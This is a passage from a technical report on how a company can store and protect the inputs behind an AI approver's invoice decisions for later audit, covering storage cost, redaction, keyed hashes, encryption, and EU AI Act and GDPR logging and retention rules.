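When the approver searches a document collection, the storage cost depends on what the company wants to reconstruct. The passages it received are already part of the 240 kilobytes. To find out what else the search could have returned, an investigator needs the collection and its search index as they were on the day of the decision. In one of AWS's examples, an index of 10 million entries takes 59 gigabytes and costs $3.54 a month to store. Saving a copy for every decision would take 5.9 petabytes a day. But the company in the example replaces the index's contents once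 every six months, or about 10 gigabytes a month, so it could store each entry once and record the dates when it was in use.

A live database changes much faster. If the company's accounts took up one terabyte, copying them for every decision would fill 100 petabytes a day. Storing the result of the bank-details lookup takes a few hundred bytes and preserves everything the approver received from it. That is enough for an approver that only reads what the harness gives it. An approver that makes its own lookups might run a different query on a rerun, and the stored results wouldn't contain the answer. To answer that query, the company would need a log of every change to the database so that it could restore the accounts to their state at the time of the original decision.

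Cost is therefore a constraint on storing large numbers of images and the changing systems that an approver can search, but not on storing the text it received. Yu and colleagues are less concerned about the price of disk space than about the obligations that come with keeping the data.

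## How can the record be kept when it contains other people's data?

An approver's full input often includes data about people who had no part in the decision. In the invoice case, the bank-details lookup returns the supplier's account number and perhaps the name of its billing clerk. The manager who wrote the hold to direct the purchasing agent may not expect an auditor to read it a year later. The search step may have retrieved a market report that the company is licensed to read but not to copy. If the agent ran a command that printed a configuration file, the tool output may contain a password.

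A company that protects only the lookup result can leave copies of the same data exposed elsewhere in the record. The approver may repeat the account number in its reasoning, and a compactor may copy it into a summary. Storing the tokens as numbers doesn't hide the data, because anyone with the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can turn the numbers back into text.

### Metadata or full content?

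The best argument for keeping only metadata, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, is that people rarely need the text. If 20 of a year's 36.5 million decisions lead to a dispute, the company stores about 1.8 million inputs for each one it uses. A full-text log also combines text from the accounts, contracts and mailboxes, which normally have separate access rules. An engineer who can't open the accounts could read account numbers in the log, and a single theft of the log would expose text from all three sources.

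Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata rather than raw text, for reasons of privacy and proportionality. They also warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. Their software library records a hash of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text.

The argument for keeping the full content is that the text may be the only evidence of what went wrong. Metadata can't show whether the manager's hold reached the approver. The people whose data is in the record may need that evidence too, even though deleting the text would protect their confidentiality. If the supplier suspects that the company paid a fraudster despite a warning, a company that kept only metadata can't confirm or refute it, and the supplier has to rely on the company's account.

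A company can keep the full text for a limited time, separately from its ordinary logs, and keep only metadata after that. The case for keeping the full text is strongest in the weeks when most disputes begin and weakest for old decisions that nobody has questioned.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies will start from the defaults of their logging software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what software should record about each call to a model. A span is the record of one operation, such as calling a model or running a tool.

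| Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the user opts in |
|---|---|
| Provider, requested model and responding model | System instructions |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, and the seed if the request has one | Input messages |
| Number of input and output tokens, including cached ones | Output messages |
| Reason the model stopped, and any error | Tool definitions |
| Identifiers of the response and the conversation | Arguments and results of tool calls |

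With these defaults, the record of the invoice decision would show which model ran, that it read 60,000 tokens, and that it stopped normally. It wouldn't show that the model approved the payment, because recording the output is also opt-in. The harness would have to log the verdict separately.

OpenTelemetry leaves out the content because it is often large and sensitive. Recording it can raise storage costs and conflict with regulations, and a company may need different access rules for user data than for operational data. The only reason OpenTelemetry gives for leaving out tool definitions is their size.

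OpenTelemetry's conventions describe two ways to record content. Software can put it directly in the spans, which suits test environments and storage that complies with privacy rules. For systems in live use, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span. Software may also let users filter or shorten the messages, so a company that has opted in to recording content can still have an incomplete record of the input.

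An optional upload hook makes the second approach more practical. The logging software should call the hook for every request, even if the company keeps only a sample of its spans. The hook receives the messages before the software writes them to the span, and it can change them. A company could use it to save an encrypted copy of the original and then remove the account number from the version in the ordinary log. The conventions don't yet define a common format for references to the stored content, so each company has to devise its own.

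These details come from a version that is no longer maintained by OpenTelemetry, whose *Generative AI semantic conventions* now redirects readers to a separate repository. In its overview of the current conventions, the software company TrueFoundry still describes the content as opt-in. The advice on tool definitions seems to have softened. The old version recommended against recording them by default, while the later list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* advises only against filling in their optional properties.

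### Redaction, and why a rerun then tests something else

Redaction removes sensitive text or replaces it with a marker. It works well for passwords, since an investigator almost never needs the password itself. The marker should identify the removed text as a password, because having a password in the input is itself a security problem.

Redacting account numbers can hide a mismatch between documents. Suppose the contract lists the supplier's old account and the invoice lists a new one. If the redaction software replaces both with "[ACCOUNT]", the documents appear to agree, and both a human reader and a model would miss the discrepancy that should have stopped the payment.

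Consistent labels such as "[ACCOUNT A]" and "[ACCOUNT B]" would preserve the discrepancy but hide other details of the numbers. For example, the first two letters of an international account number give its country, and an unexpected country might have made the approver suspicious. The company could substitute invented numbers with the same country codes, but two numbers that originally differed by one digit might then look completely different.

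Redaction replaces the input c in the first section's formula with a different input, c′, so a rerun draws its verdict from P(· | c′). Redaction alone could therefore cause the rerun to deny a payment that the approver would have approved every time given the original input.

The company can measure this effect only while it still has the original. It could run each version 20 times and store the results. If the approver approves 19 times with the original and 18 times with the redacted version, there is no sign that the redaction matters much, although a test this small could miss a moderate effect. If the redacted version leads to only 8 approvals, the company knows that later reruns of the redacted version will be misleading.

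Shah and Kathrotia describe a way to avoid the problem: the harness replaces sensitive tool outputs with variables before the model reads them. The approver might receive "[ACCOUNT B], no previous payments", so an exact copy of its input would be complete without the account number. But the approver can't examine the number, so ordinary code has to check it, and the company must record what that code did.

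### What a hash can and cannot prove

If the supplier has kept the contract, an investigator can use a stored hash to check whether it is the version the approver received. The copy has to match exactly, because one extra space changes the hash as much as a new clause would. If the approver received only extracted passages, the company needs a hash of those too.

A lost document can't be recovered from its hash. A typical hash has 256 bits, while the 240-kilobyte input in the invoice example has 1.92 million. A huge number of possible inputs therefore share each hash, and nothing in the hash shows which one was the original.

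An account number is different because there are few possibilities to check. A German account number in the international format consists of the country code, two check digits, an eight-digit bank code and a ten-digit account number. Anyone who knows the bank has at most

10¹⁰ = 10 billion

numbers to try, since the check digits follow from the rest. One graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes per second with SHA-256, a common method, so trying every number takes less than ten seconds. If the bank is unknown and there are 3,000 possible bank codes, the search takes a little over eight hours. Ten billion possibilities amount to only about 33 bits, far fewer than the 256 in the hash, so a match almost certainly reveals the right number.

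Hashing a longer text doesn't protect the secret part if the attacker knows the rest. An employee who has the policy, the contract and the prompt template might be missing only the account number, and could try each possible number until the hash of the whole input matches. Short messages are also easy to test. Someone who suspects that the manager wrote "Don't pay this supplier" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the recorded hash.

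A keyed hash prevents these guesses. It combines the text with a secret key:

t = HMAC(k, a)

Here a is the account number, k is the key, t is the value in the record, and HMAC is a standard way of computing a keyed hash. An attacker without k can't test a guess at the account number. An investigator with k can compute the HMAC of the account number the bank reports and check whether it equals t. The software must write account numbers the same way every time, because "DE12 3456" and "DE123456" give different results.

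Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that people need to review. For screenshots, which keyed hashes can't replace, they suggest removing visible personal data before archiving.

If the company uses the same key throughout, the same account always produces the same value. This lets an investigator find every decision about an account without seeing its number, but it also lets anyone with access to the log build a profile of the supplier's payments. Changing the key each month would limit both the search and the profiling.

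Plain hashes can also undermine a later deletion. If the company stores each piece of text under its hash, as in the method for saving space, deleting the piece leaves its hash in every record that used it. Someone could still recover a short piece by guessing. To prevent this, the company can generate a long random value r for each piece x and store the hash of both together:

h = H(r ‖ x)

where ‖ means joining the two. It keeps r with the text and deletes both at the same time. The hash h can stay in the log, so a chain of hashes still passes its checks, but nobody can test guesses about x without r.

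### Encryption, key destruction and restricted access

Encryption lets the company keep the exact text and control who reads it. If each piece of the input has its own key, an investigator can open the manager's message without opening the supplier's bank details. The keys should be held by someone other than the log's administrators, who could otherwise read everything.

A stronger arrangement divides control between two parties. Shah and Kathrotia cite a national system for identifying AI agents in which two public agencies each hold part of the information that links an agent to its owner. To identify the owner, an authority needs a separate legal order for each agency. A company could similarly require approval from its audit department and its data protection officer before anyone opens an input.

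Encryption also makes deletion easier. If a piece of text exists in several backups, the company can destroy its encryption key instead of finding and erasing every copy. The encrypted text remains, but nobody can read it. This works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody has saved the decrypted text elsewhere. The company also has to decide in advance how much text each key protects. If one key protects a whole day's inputs, destroying it to erase one clerk's name would erase the other 99,999 inputs too.

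| Technique | What an investigator can read | Possible reruns | Can it confirm a copy someone still has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The remaining text | Only on a changed input | Not the removed text |
| Plain hash | Nothing, unless the text is guessable | Exact input only if someone has the original | Yes |
| Keyed hash | Nothing, unless the key holder can guess it | Exact input only if someone has the original | Yes, with the key |
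| Encryption | Everything, with the key | Exact input, with the key | Yes, with the key |
| Encryption after key destruction | Nothing | None | Only with a separate hash and any secret value it needs |
| Access only for investigators | Everything | Exact input | Yes |

Restricting access preserves the most evidence, but the text still exists, so thieves could steal it or a court could demand it. Someone also has to monitor how investigators use their access. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export from the audit trail as a new event, so that others can see who inspected which evidence and when.

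Erasing one person's data also requires finding all of it. If the supplier's clerk appears in a lookup result, a summary and a note in the agent's memory, the company has to delete the clerk's data from all three. A record of where each passage came from and where it went makes this much easier, so some extra record-keeping can help protect privacy.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of some AI systems, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data they can keep and for how long.

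The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), these are systems used for listed purposes, such as employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, and safety components of certain regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the credit category covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect fraud. A system that approves supplier invoices probably falls outside these categories, but one that decides on loans to individuals probably falls within them.

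The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events (logs)" automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same rule for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

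These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A system already in use by then is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

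Article 12 doesn't expressly require a copy of the full input. It mentions input data only for certain biometric identification systems, which must be able to record the input that led to a match. This suggests that the legislators deliberately left out a general requirement to record input data. The appliedAI Institute similarly finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

But a log of only times and verdicts might not be enough to identify some risks, such as an approver sometimes refusing loans because a document search returned an outdated policy. The appliedAI Institute connects this part of Article 12 with finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A reasonable reading is that the Act requires logs detailed enough to serve its listed purposes, which may sometimes mean including parts of the input. Technical standards may settle this. Until they are approved, the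 Spanish AI agency AESIA offers a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

If a high-risk system automatically writes full inputs into its event log, the six-month minimum retention period may apply to them too. Storing the inputs separately from the events makes it easier to justify deleting them sooner.

The GDPR, by contrast, limits what a company can keep. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and allows a company to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 lets people ask a company to erase their data in several situations, including when the company no longer needs it. Possible future use is therefore a weak reason to keep every input for seven years, even if storage is cheap.

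The right to erasure has exceptions. A company can keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the supplier's clerk asks for erasure while the company and the supplier are arguing about the 48,000 euros, the company can probably keep the relevant parts of the record. The dispute wouldn't justify keeping the clerk's name in thousands of other inputs.

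The GDPR protects people, so it covers a self-employed plumber's account number but generally not a limited company's. Even where the GDPR doesn't apply, the supplier's contract may require confidentiality. Replacing personal data with keyed hashes doesn't take it outside the GDPR, at least for a company that holds the key and can link the hashes back to people.

The AI Act can also require companies to keep records longer than its six-month minimum. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies it directly supervises to retain all data and documents needed to assess their compliance. Such an order could suspend a company's normal deletion schedule.

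### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered consumer chats and requests from many business customers who used OpenAI's API, but not those with an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing.

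OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

The users who wrote those conversations were not parties to the lawsuit, and the supplier in the invoice case could be in the same position. If the company's approver had run on OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI might have had to preserve an output that quoted the supplier's account number, whatever the company had promised about its own records.

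A court can also order a company not to destroy encryption keys, so destroying keys protects only the data whose keys were destroyed before the order. A company that hurries to delete evidence once it expects a lawsuit can face penalties. Companies should therefore delete records on a regular schedule and have a way to suspend deletion for individual records.

### The invoice record, field by field

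For the invoice, the company could combine these techniques as follows.

| Field | In the ordinary log | In the encrypted store |
|---|---|---|
| Model, settings, time and verdict | In full | Not needed |
| System prompt, payment policy and tool definitions | Version number and hash | Full text, in a shared store |
| Manager's message | Sender, role marker, position and h | Full text and r |
| Contract passages | Source, version, position and h | The passages as the approver received them, and r |
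| Bank-details lookup | "No previous payments" and a keyed hash of the account number | The full result |
| Licensed market report | Title, page numbers and h | The passages, if the licence permits it, and r |
| Password in a tool output | A marker in place of the password | Nothing |
| Approver's reasoning | Length and h | Full text and r |

The company should change the exposed password immediately. It shouldn't store even a hash of the password, because many passwords are easy to guess. For a rerun, the harness can insert a made-up password of the same length, and the record should mention the substitution. If the licence doesn't allow the company to store the report, the investigator may have to get it from the publisher again and use h and r to check that the wording hasn't changed.

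Suppose the company destroys the keys for ordinary payments after 30 days. When the supplier writes after two weeks, the company suspends deletion for this record, and two authorised people open it. They can read the manager's hold and the lookup result, and rerun the approver on the exact input. They can also compute the keyed hash of the account that received the money. If it matches the hash in the log, the money went to the account in the approver's input.

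If the supplier had written after two months, the ordinary log would still show which policy the approver applied, that its input included a message from the manager, and that the account was new. It wouldn't contain the text of the message. The manager might still have the email, but without r the company couldn't prove that the approver had received that exact text.

Keeping r for longer would allow that proof, but anyone with access to r and the log could also test guesses about the message. The company could instead give r to the manager when it destroys its own copy. The manager could then prove what the message said, and the company could no longer test guesses about it.
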